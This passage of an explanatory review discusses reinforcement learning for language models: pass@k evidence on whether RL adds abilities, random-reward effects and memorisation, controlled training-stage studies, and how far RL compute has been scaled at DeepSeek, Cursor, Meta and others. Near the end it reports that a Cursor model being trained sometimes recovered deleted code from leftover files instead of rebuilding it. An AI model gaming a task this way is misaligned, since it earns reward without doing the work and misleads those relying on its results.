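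The saved attempts can also train a different model. A GRPO update relies on attempts from the current model or a very recent version of it, while saved text remains usable for later models, including ones with a different tokenizer. Training on this text also doesn't require running the environment. The long solutions in Llama's midtraining are an example, since they came from models that had learned to reason partly through RL.

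In the ECHO experiments, one version of Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned on about 15,000 demonstrations of terminal work by a stronger model, GLM-4.6. The paper does not say whether unsuccessful demonstrations were removed. Before any RL, this fine-tuning raised the model's success rate on TerminalBench-2.0 from 1.6 to 5.6 per cent, more than GRPO alone achieved. On unseen tasks like those in the RL training, GRPO alone helped more, raising the success rate from 34.2 to 54.9 per cent, while the demonstrations raised it to 38.5. These comparisons do not hold computing equal, and they leave out the computing used to train GLM-4.6.

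Keeping only successful attempts has drawbacks. A model that knows the answers to 20 per cent of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest will get 40 per cent right, and half of its correct answers will be lucky guesses, possibly with faulty reasoning. Easy tasks also supply more of the training text. With 16 attempts each, a task that the model solves 90 per cent of the time yields about 14 successes, while one it solves 5 per cent of the time yields fewer than one on average. Unless the developer limits the number of attempts kept per task, the next model will train mostly on tasks that the previous one already usually solved.

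ECHO can partly replace demonstrations. With ECHO, the plain Qwen3-8B reached 63.7 per cent on the unseen tasks, about the same as the fine-tuned model with GRPO (63.5 per cent). On TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO closed only half of the gap between the two models. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that an agent can learn from its own attempts how terminals respond, but that demonstrations also show it which commands to try first, how to divide up a task and when to stop.

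## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Because RL trains a model on its own attempts, some researchers argue that it only makes the model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Others argue that RL can teach a model to solve problems it could not have solved before. If the first group is right, pretraining limits what RL can achieve, and developers have to get new abilities from next-token prediction.

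### Testing the dispute with pass@k

A model's average score rises whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones, so researchers instead use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. When k is large, pass@k is roughly the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5 per cent of the time. Given 64 attempts at one problem, it has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) of solving it at least once. Suppose also that after RL, the model always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40.

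| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 8 | 34% | 60% |
| 18 | 60% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

RL has made this model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but when it gets many attempts at each problem, it now solves fewer problems than it did before RL. If RL had added abilities, the trained model would solve more problems than the original however many attempts both models made.

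Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead run a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, pass@4 is 1 − C(14, 4)/C(16, 4) = 1 − 1,001/1,820, or 45 per cent.

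### Base models that overtake their RL-trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, a mathematical version of the 7B model, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested two coding models and one that reads images. The largest number of attempts per problem (k) was between 128 and 1,024, depending on the test.

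The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, in some cases by nearly 30 points, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

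Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

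Most of the drop in pass@256 came after step 150, when pass@1 was still rising quickly on the training problems but hardly at all on unseen ones. With 128 problems per step, 450 steps cover the 2,000 training problems about 29 times, so some of the drop may come from overtraining on a small set.

Yue and colleagues also compared six RL algorithms. One of them, Reinforce++, scored about half a point higher than the base model at pass@256 on all three sets of problems. The results are good evidence that these RL runs added little coverage, but weaker evidence that RL must reduce it.

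Even if RL only brings out existing solutions, many are left to bring out. The base model solved 69.1 per cent of the unseen problems within 256 attempts, while none of the RL-trained models solved more than about 28 per cent on the first. Distillation, by contrast, improved results at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues found this with a Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and they attribute the improvement over its base model to reasoning patterns learned from the stronger model.

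### Whether the correct answers came from sound reasoning

Pass@k counts a lucky guess as a correct answer. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked one at random each time would have a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted a problem as solved only if the reasoning was also correct. They tested Qwen2.5-32B and an RL-trained version of it, a pair Yue and colleagues had also tested, and had a model with 8 billion weights check each solution several times. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. With the stricter count, the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because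 Qwen2.5-32B's training data predates that competition.

The two groups disagree about the facts as well as the measure. Yue and colleagues read the base models' solutions to the hardest problems those models had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school problems and for 5 of 6 clear cases from AIME 2024. Wen and colleagues report that their base model frequently reached correct answers through flawed reasoning. Yue and colleagues' hand checks covered few problems, and the AIME ones used a smaller model. Wen and colleagues' automatic checks covered far more, but may have rejected some correct solutions that merely skipped steps.

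Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO favours sound reasoning, provided that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. If p is the share of attempts with sound reasoning, and a and b are the success rates with and without it, then:

average advantage of a sound attempt = (1 − p) × (a − b) / standard deviation of the rewards

This is positive whenever a is larger than b. But the proof concerns sound attempts that the model already makes. If p is zero, the model never produces a sound attempt to reinforce, so the theorem is compatible with the view that RL only brings out abilities the model already has.

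### Longer training and interactive tasks

Another reply is that the RL runs were too short. Mingjie Liu and colleagues tested longer runs in a 2025 project called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before the models could explore properly. They found new reasoning patterns after longer training, but they also acknowledged a loss in pass@k, so their results don't settle the question in favour of RL.

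Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron as a clearer counterexample. Its developers reported that this RL-trained model had higher pass@k for k up to 1,024. The model kept its lead on a recent set of programming problems, where a model is very unlikely to pass all the tests by guessing.

Some apparent counterexamples use too few attempts per question (k) to show whether the starting model would catch up. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that three RL-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights stayed well ahead of their starting models, but it tested at most 16 attempts per question. In the example with 100 problems, the base model does not catch up until the eighteenth attempt.

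Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might add more when a model acts over several turns, since the environment then returns information that the model could not have written itself. *SkillScaffold* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B on τ²-Bench, a test in which agents handle airline, retail and telecom requests:

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 20.3% | 39.6% | 49.5% |
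| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.9% | 75.1% | 85.2% |
| GRPO | 60.0% | 82.1% | 87.1% |

GRPO's lead over supervised fine-tuning shrank from 14.1 points to 1.9, and on the airline tasks fine-tuning was 4 points ahead with eight attempts (k = 8). Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. Both methods still scored far higher than prompting, but eight attempts are too few to show what the original model could have done with more attempts.

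### Random rewards that improve a model

If RL mainly brings out existing abilities, it might sometimes work even when the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards often brought no gain on Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

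Shao and colleagues propose GRPO's clipping as the explanation. With a limit of 20 per cent on the change in a token's probability, clipping can't stop upward pushes on a token that starts at 0.9, because its probability would have to reach 1.08, but it does stop downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.72. A token that starts at 0.02 can reach both limits, 0.024 and 0.016. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so clipping leaves a net upward push on tokens that the model already favours.

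Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing program code without running it. During reinforcement learning, the share of its answers that did this rose from 65 to over 90 per cent. If code reasoning works better for this model than its other methods, using it more often raises the score. A model without a useful habit of this kind would not gain in this way.

Memorised test problems are another possible cause. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. On a benchmark that could not have been in the models' training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found signs of the same memorisation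 in the newer Qwen3-8B, though RL seemed to activate it less strongly.

Part of the measured gain from RL may only reflect a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the difference between Qwen and Llama, but noted that the official chat format substantially lowers the scores of Qwen base models. RL can then recover the points lost to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu more broadly criticise RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for reporting base-model scores that differ from those in official releases or standardised tests.

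Memorisation and clipping may not fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping under random rewards makes a model more confident, but that this alone does not improve its answers. They also argue that random rewards can help even without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

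The starting model matters on any of these accounts. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo 2, taken from different points in its training, on the same attempts with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. Models also differ in how well they tolerate wrong labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen models kept improving at mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the training labels wrong, while Llama got worse once half were wrong. Qwen also got worse at that point on graph problems.

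These findings weaken many RL results, since a gain by Qwen2.5 on an old mathematics test does not show that the model learned from the reward. They also complicate the pass@k comparison, because a base model that has memorised a solution may recall it in one of several hundred attempts, which makes its reasoning look broader than it is.

### A controlled study of the training stages

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what Qwen's corpus contained. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) describes experiments that avoided this problem because the researchers generated all the training data themselves. (This is Xiang Yue, not the Yang Yue who led the pass@k study.) They trained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems about settings such as zoos and schools. Each problem required a known number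 of arithmetic operations, and an answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

The researchers pretrained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

| Test problems | Base model in 128 attempts | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all | Raises pass@1 but not pass@128 |
| 11–14 operations | Solves some | Raises pass@128 when RL uses problems of this length |
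| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | Raises pass@128 when RL uses problems with 11–14 operations |

In the best case, pass@128 rose by 42 points. RL on problems that were too easy or too hard did not produce such gains. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two sides have been testing different things. Mathematics and coding benchmarks resemble the first row because pretraining already covers them well, while studies that report new abilities mostly use artificial tasks that it hardly covers.

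The study also compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between RL and midtraining, which here meant next-token prediction on problems with 11 to 14 operations. For test problems of that length, midtraining followed by a little RL gave the best pass@1. For the longest problems, spending most of the compute on RL worked better, though combining the two beat RL alone by 10.8 points. The models seem to have learned the steps with less compute through prediction, while RL did more to help them build longer solutions.

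Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 on the longest problems by another 4 to 5 points. Software can check every step in an artificial world, but checking steps in ordinary mathematics requires a judge, with the same risk of error as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

### Starting from a pass rate of zero

A model whose true pass rate on a task is zero cannot learn the task from a pass-or-fail reward on that task alone, but a measured pass rate of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. Wen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B attempt each of about 17,000 training questions 64 times, and classed a question as hard if every attempt failed. During RL, the model began to answer some of the hard questions, and a growing share of its correct answers had sound reasoning. But a question with a true pass rate of 1 per cent has a 53 per cent chance of producing 64 failures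 in 64 attempts, so RL could have made rare successes common on many of the hard questions.

Zhang and colleagues' results on problems with 15 to 20 operations are better evidence that RL can add abilities. The base model almost never solved these problems, and the RL runs that helped used shorter ones. The models had learned to combine familiar operations into longer chains than they had seen in either stage of training. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result from Lifan Yuan and others (2025), whose RL-trained models could apply functions in combinations that were absent from their training and that the base model could not handle. They also cite ProRL's gains on artificial puzzles where the starting models did badly, and work by Sun and others (2025) in which RL led to new strategies for families of complex problems.

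However, RL could not teach the model the basic operations. In another experiment, pretraining covered one setting thoroughly but included only the simplest problems from a second. RL then used problems of all lengths from both. When the second setting made up 0.1 per cent or less of the pretraining data, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to it. At 1 per cent, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in that setting, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

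Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. A model that can add and multiply can already do each step of a 20-step solution, but if it never combines them correctly in 128 attempts, a user would say it cannot solve the problem.

### Transfer to other subjects and forgetting

Zhang and colleagues' two settings used the same arithmetic in different words. Transfer from mathematics to other subjects is harder. Wen and colleagues examined an RL-trained 32B model that had improved greatly on competition mathematics but did no better than its base model on Minerva. They suggest that the cause was a mismatch in subject and format, since Minerva includes many physics problems with free-form answers, while the RL data contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

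Format can also make transfer look larger than it is. Graders often read only the answer in a marked box, so a base model that works out the right answer but leaves the box empty scores zero. If the model learns to fill in the box during mathematics training, it will also score higher on physics or law tests with the same format, without knowing more physics or law. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) investigates how much of RL's improvement outside the trained subject comes from this effect. It also describes a widely used evaluation program that searches the rest of the text for a letter when a multiple-choice answer is missing from the box, so the measured gain can depend on the scoring program.

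Results from complete training recipes also suggest that skills learned through RL transfer only partly to other tasks. R1-Zero excelled at competition mathematics but was poor at following instructions, and Surge AI's coding model improved at command-line work mostly when it had the same tools as in training. RL on mathematics and code seems to teach some general habits, such as checking one's work, but developers still train models on office tasks to make them good at office work.

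There is reason to expect RL to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, because RL reweights text that the model already produces, while fine-tuning pushes it towards text that someone else wrote. *Sparse but Critical* also found that RL changes a model's predictions at far fewer positions than fine-tuning does. But RL can still make a model forget. Olmo 3 got worse at recalling facts, and NVIDIA's model got much worse at other tasks when it trained in one environment at a time.

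### Which findings may hold only for small open models

Wen and colleagues note that most studies use models with at most 32 billion weights because RL is expensive. The finding that base models overtake RL-trained ones comes from models in this range, trained with the short, mostly single-subject recipes of early 2025. The large gains from random rewards depend on particular Qwen models. The threshold of 1 per cent comes from experiments with 100-million-weight models and artificial text, so it may not hold for real corpora.

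RL might add more new abilities to larger models than to smaller ones, or fewer. A stronger base model succeeds more often on hard tasks, which gives RL more successes to reinforce, but it may also leave fewer problems that only RL could make solvable. Checking would take hundreds of attempts per problem from both the base model and the RL-trained model, and the leading companies rarely release their base models. DeepSeek did release the 671-billion-weight base model behind R1-Zero. R1-Zero's average accuracy rose greatly during RL, but that could happen whether or not RL extended the set of problems the model could solve.

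The need for at least one success, or some partial credit, does not depend on size. It follows from the formula for the update.

### Reinforcement learning without web text

In some settings, RL can create abilities that a model didn't have before. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with random weights and the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. It didn't learn from human games, so it had no existing skill for RL to bring out. Yue and colleagues point to two differences between its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, and language models.

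One difference between Go and language generation is the number of possible actions. A Go player has at most 361 points to choose from, while a language model may choose among more than 100,000 tokens, thousands of times per answer. A game of random Go moves still ends with a winner, but random tokens almost never form a correct proof. Self-play also matches each player with an equally strong opponent, so each side wins about half the time, and a win-or-lose result carries the most information when the odds are even.

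The other difference is that a language model starts with what it learned in pretraining. Pretraining makes success possible, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to familiar text, since most departures from it are nonsense and earn no reward. On this argument, any limit on what RL can add comes from the difficulty of exploring language, not from RL itself.

In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) tested agents that fall between these two cases. The agents started with 5 to 50 million random weights and never trained on web text. They learned first by next-token prediction on successful attempts by much larger language models, then by RL in three environments. Crafter is a survival game with 22 achievements, WebShop is a simulated shop, and Alfworld-Dialogue consists of household tasks in which the agent has to ask for missing details.

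| Environment | Model that gave the demonstrations | Agent after RL | Agent after RL with extra teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, achievements per game | 12 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| WebShop, tasks completed | 70% | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Alfworld-Dialogue, unseen tasks completed | 67.9% | 74.4% | – |

The extra teaching further trained the agent to predict the larger models' responses and penalized it for drifting from the language it had first learned. This helped in the first two environments but lowered success on Alfworld-Dialogue's validation tasks by 10 points. The Crafter and WebShop figures come from training, so only the Alfworld-Dialogue result shows improvement on new tasks.

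An image-based version of the Crafter agent, with 12.6 million weights, averaged 9.0 achievements after imitation and 18.5 after 50 million decisions of RL with extra teaching. Sorokin and colleagues list scores of 16.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 15.0 for Claude Opus 5, which both played from text descriptions. The comparison is loose because the inputs and test procedures differed, but it shows how much RL can improve a tiny model at one game.

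Web text still influenced the agents indirectly, through the models that gave the demonstrations. The agents had also achieved some success through imitation before RL began. RL then made them better than those models in two of the three environments, which imitation alone would not be expected to do.

RL also damaged the agents' language where the reward did not depend on it. After RL alone, 72 per cent of the Crafter agent's responses repeated the marker that should appear once before an action, compared with none after imitation. With the extra teaching, the figure was 3 per cent, although that agent also received only about half as much RL.

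## How far reinforcement learning has been scaled

Developers have been using much more computing for RL, whether it adds abilities or only brings out existing ones. Calling RL the dominant part of training could mean that it uses most of the computing or that it produces most of the recent gains. These claims need separate evidence, since a developer could use most of its computing for RL and still get much of its progress from better pretraining.

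### RL's share of training compute

DeepSeek has published some of the clearest figures. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pretraining V3 took 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one processor), while all of its post-training took 5,000. R1-Zero, which started from V3's base model, took 100,000 GPU-hours of RL. That is 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). For a later model, DeepSeek set a post-training budget of more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost.

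Some companies claim that RL takes up a much higher share of their training compute. xAI's launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 included a chart, reproduced in Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, suggesting that RL had used about as much computing as pretraining. In February 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, said in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it had built its new coding model by scaling RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model as its predecessor. It claimed that post-training used more computing than pretraining the base model.

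Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* claims that 85 per cent of the computing for this later version went into "additional training and RL". If the other 15 per cent was the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, the open model that Composer 2.5 started from, the later training used nearly six times as much computing as the pretraining. But the 85 per cent also includes further next-token prediction, and Cursor does not give a figure for RL alone.

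| Model | Later training compared with pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2%, all post-training | Published GPU-hours |
| R1-Zero | 3.75%, RL only | Published GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | About 12%, extension of the RL run only | Published processor time |
| Grok 4 | About 100%, RL only | Company chart |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100%, all post-training | Company claim |
| Composer 2.5 | Perhaps 570%, including further prediction | Calculated from a company claim |
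| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not disclosed | – |

These percentages also depend on whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or arithmetic operations. Processors do less arithmetic per hour during RL, because much of the time is spent generating attempts one token at a time. Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15 to 35 per cent of a processor's theoretical capacity and RL 5 to 20 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a developer that used equal GPU-hours for both would do half as many operations in RL as in pretraining.

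RL is no longer always a small addition to pretraining, but the evidence that it uses most of the computing comes from company claims, the clearest of which concern specialised coding models. Ord says AI companies are reluctant to discuss RL compute. In November 2025, he guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite spending as much on RL as on pretraining, but were probably close.

### Fitting an S-shaped curve

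For pretraining, developers can use scaling laws to estimate what more computing will bring. Khatri and colleagues looked for a similar rule for RL. They measured the pass rate on problems held out of training, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted better than the power laws used for pretraining loss:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the computing spent on RL, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited computing. C_mid is the computing needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The next table uses illustrative values, with a starting pass rate of 20 per cent, a ceiling of 60 per cent and a midpoint of 1,000 GPU-hours.

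| GPU-hours of RL | Pass rate, B = 1 | Pass rate, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 10,000 | 56.4% | 59.6% |
| 100,000 | 59.6% | 60.0% |

With B = 1, increasing the computing from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds 16.4 points, but the next tenfold increase adds only 3.2.

The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test this, mostly training a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems. For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict pass rates over the next 50,000. The measured rates closely followed the prediction. The curve also predicted later results for a larger model and for a run that combined mathematics with code.

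The ceiling depends on the training method. The software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Longer answers and larger batches also raised the ceiling, though both slowed progress at first. A developer who compared methods only in short runs could therefore choose one with a lower ceiling.

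Starting with a larger model also helped, as Llama 4 Scout surpassed the 8-billion-weight model's results using a sixth as much computing for RL. The fitted ceiling therefore applies to a particular model, dataset and method. Khatri and colleagues also fitted their curves to results on problems from the same collection as the training problems, so the accuracy of their predictions does not guarantee similar accuracy on other kinds of task.

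Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also tested predictions on other tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics in one run and on mathematics and code in another. They fitted the S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps, and also a simpler rule in which every tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points. They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing.

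The simpler rule and the S-shaped curve fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the mixed run levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicts. Steady early gains therefore do not show how much further performance can improve. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports similar steady gains from a commercial model. On the training tasks, both pass@1 and pass@16 rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and accuracy also rose on tasks held out of training. The pass@16 gain suggests that the model kept a range of working approaches, although the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed far more than 16 attempts to match the RL-trained models.

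Other researchers have looked for rules for dividing computing power. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws as RL computing increases. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends sampling more problems when there is time for only a few updates, and more attempts per problem in longer runs. Khatri and colleagues found that the split between problems and attempts hardly mattered when the total number of attempts per update was fixed, though they did not test very large batches.

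### Ord's comparison with longer thinking

A developer can also improve a reasoning model's answers by letting it generate more tokens per question, which increases inference compute. Ord estimates that increasing inference compute 100-fold improves performance about as much as increasing RL compute 10,000-fold.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Both show accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition as computing increases about 100-fold. More inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while more RL raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent. RL therefore gained about half as many points for each tenfold increase, so it needs about twice as many tenfold increases to bring the same improvement:

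RL increase needed ≈ (inference increase)²

A later OpenAI chart extends the RL curve to o3. Over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 per cent, which fits the estimate. By the same rule, a tenfold increase in RL should raise accuracy about as much as using three times as much inference. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. On two other tests, GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3. This would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but Ord did not know how much RL GPT-5 had received, so the comparison cannot confirm his rule.

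Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first because it started from such a small base that even large increases added little to total training compute. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total if pretraining stays the same size.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09 times |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8 times |
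| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5 times |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2 times |

Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning from scaling RL a further 10- or 100-fold, after which the easy gains would end. He also estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more RL. That figure is much less certain, because it combines his rule with other researchers' estimates of how inference compares with training, one of which came from board games.

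### Objections to the estimate

The data come from one company and mostly from one mathematics competition. Ord says he could not check other leading companies' RL curves, which are usually confidential. The lines in OpenAI's charts are probably the middle parts of S-shaped curves. Near the ceiling, extra RL would improve performance much less than his rule predicts, though a better method or a larger starting model could raise the ceiling.

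Ord connects the slow gains with the small amount of information in each reward, but that shortage alone does not explain them. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same thing, its curve would shift to the right but rise just as steeply.

Longer attempts are a better explanation. If a model's attempts get longer in proportion to the number of updates, as R1-Zero's roughly did, total computing grows with the square of the number of updates, so a hundredfold increase in computing allows only ten times as many updates. This alone could halve the gain from each tenfold increase in computing. Developers could reduce the effect by limiting the length of attempts.

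A shortage of good tasks may also have slowed the gains. When RL was cheap, developers could add compute more easily than they could build new tasks, so models may have been trained too long on the same ones. Developers who now spend heavily on RL have more reason to pay for new tasks, which could improve the return from RL.

RL can also reduce the need for long reasoning. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers but penalised it for time spent thinking. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its answers again.

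These objections concern how much ability each increase in RL brings, so Ord's exact exchange rate may not hold for other models. Even if they are right, once RL uses as much computing as pretraining, scaling it another tenfold makes the whole training run several times more expensive.

### How much of the recent progress comes from RL

Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came only from post-training and more RL. If that is right, it is the strongest case for RL as the main source of recent progress. But the claim comes from an industry newsletter, and post-training includes supervised fine-tuning as well as RL.

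Even when the base model stays the same, part of the gain comes from longer reasoning. Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with an earlier model that he assumes was its base. On one mathematics test, the reasoning model scored about 6 percentage points higher than the earlier model would have with answers of the same length, and longer answers added another 28. RL contributed to both gains, because it taught the model to use longer reasoning. But the developer has to pay for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model, not just once as with training.

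Cursor's 2026 models allow a more direct comparison, because Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5. These are the scores that Cursor reports:

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual (coding tasks in several languages) | 73.7% | 79.8% |
| CursorBench v3.1 (Cursor's own test) | 52.2% | 63.2% |

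The small models in the ECHO experiments stayed below 11 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7 per cent, according to an OpenAI figure that Cursor includes for comparison. Models trained with large amounts of RL can therefore complete most tasks on a test that small RL-trained models nearly always fail, though they also have many more weights and far more pretraining.

Composer 2.5 improved on Composer 2 with the same original base model, and more RL was only part of the reason. Cursor also created many new tasks, continued next-token prediction, and added a form of distillation. In *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush), the company reports that a lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives similar evidence from much smaller models trained on puzzles. Among models of the same size, those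 with more pretraining still did better after supervised fine-tuning, so RL started from a stronger model.

Muse Spark shows how difficult it is to separate the causes of a new commercial model's performance. In April 2026, Meta reported that the model scored 58 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, and 38 per cent on FrontierScience Research. Meta had scaled up RL, but it had also rebuilt its pretraining to reach a given level of ability with less than a tenth of the compute that Llama 4 Maverick needed. Both scores also came from a mode that uses more inference compute by having several copies of the model reason in parallel.

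For a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, Meta "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and used more varied environments, according to a passage quoted in Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026). The passage does not include a figure for the increase. Nobody outside Meta can calculate how much of the improvement RL caused without a version trained on the same base model with less RL.

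### Long attempts and the supply of useful tasks

As developers train agents on longer tasks, one reward covers more decisions. Cursor reports that attempts can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If an agent tries to call a tool that does not exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake hardly affects the final reward.

Cursor's partial remedy is to add a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model less likely to choose the invalid tool and more likely to choose a valid one. For that turn only, training then moves the model's predictions without the hint towards its predictions with it. This is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with extra information, so it requires no stronger model, only a way to identify the mistake and supply a useful hint.

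Tasks also stop being useful as the model improves. Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems during RL, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as the run continued. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests provide the reward. A person doesn't have to write each task, but the model sometimes recovered the deleted code from leftover files instead of rebuilding it.

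Model judges can grade work that software cannot check, but *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) points out that they also use compute. When the compute budget is fixed, better grading leaves less for attempts and updates.

Cursor also trains Composer with rewards based on how users interact with new versions in its product, and it releases improved versions several times a day. This provides feedback on real work that no test covers, but a user may accept a change to a program without noticing a mistake in it.
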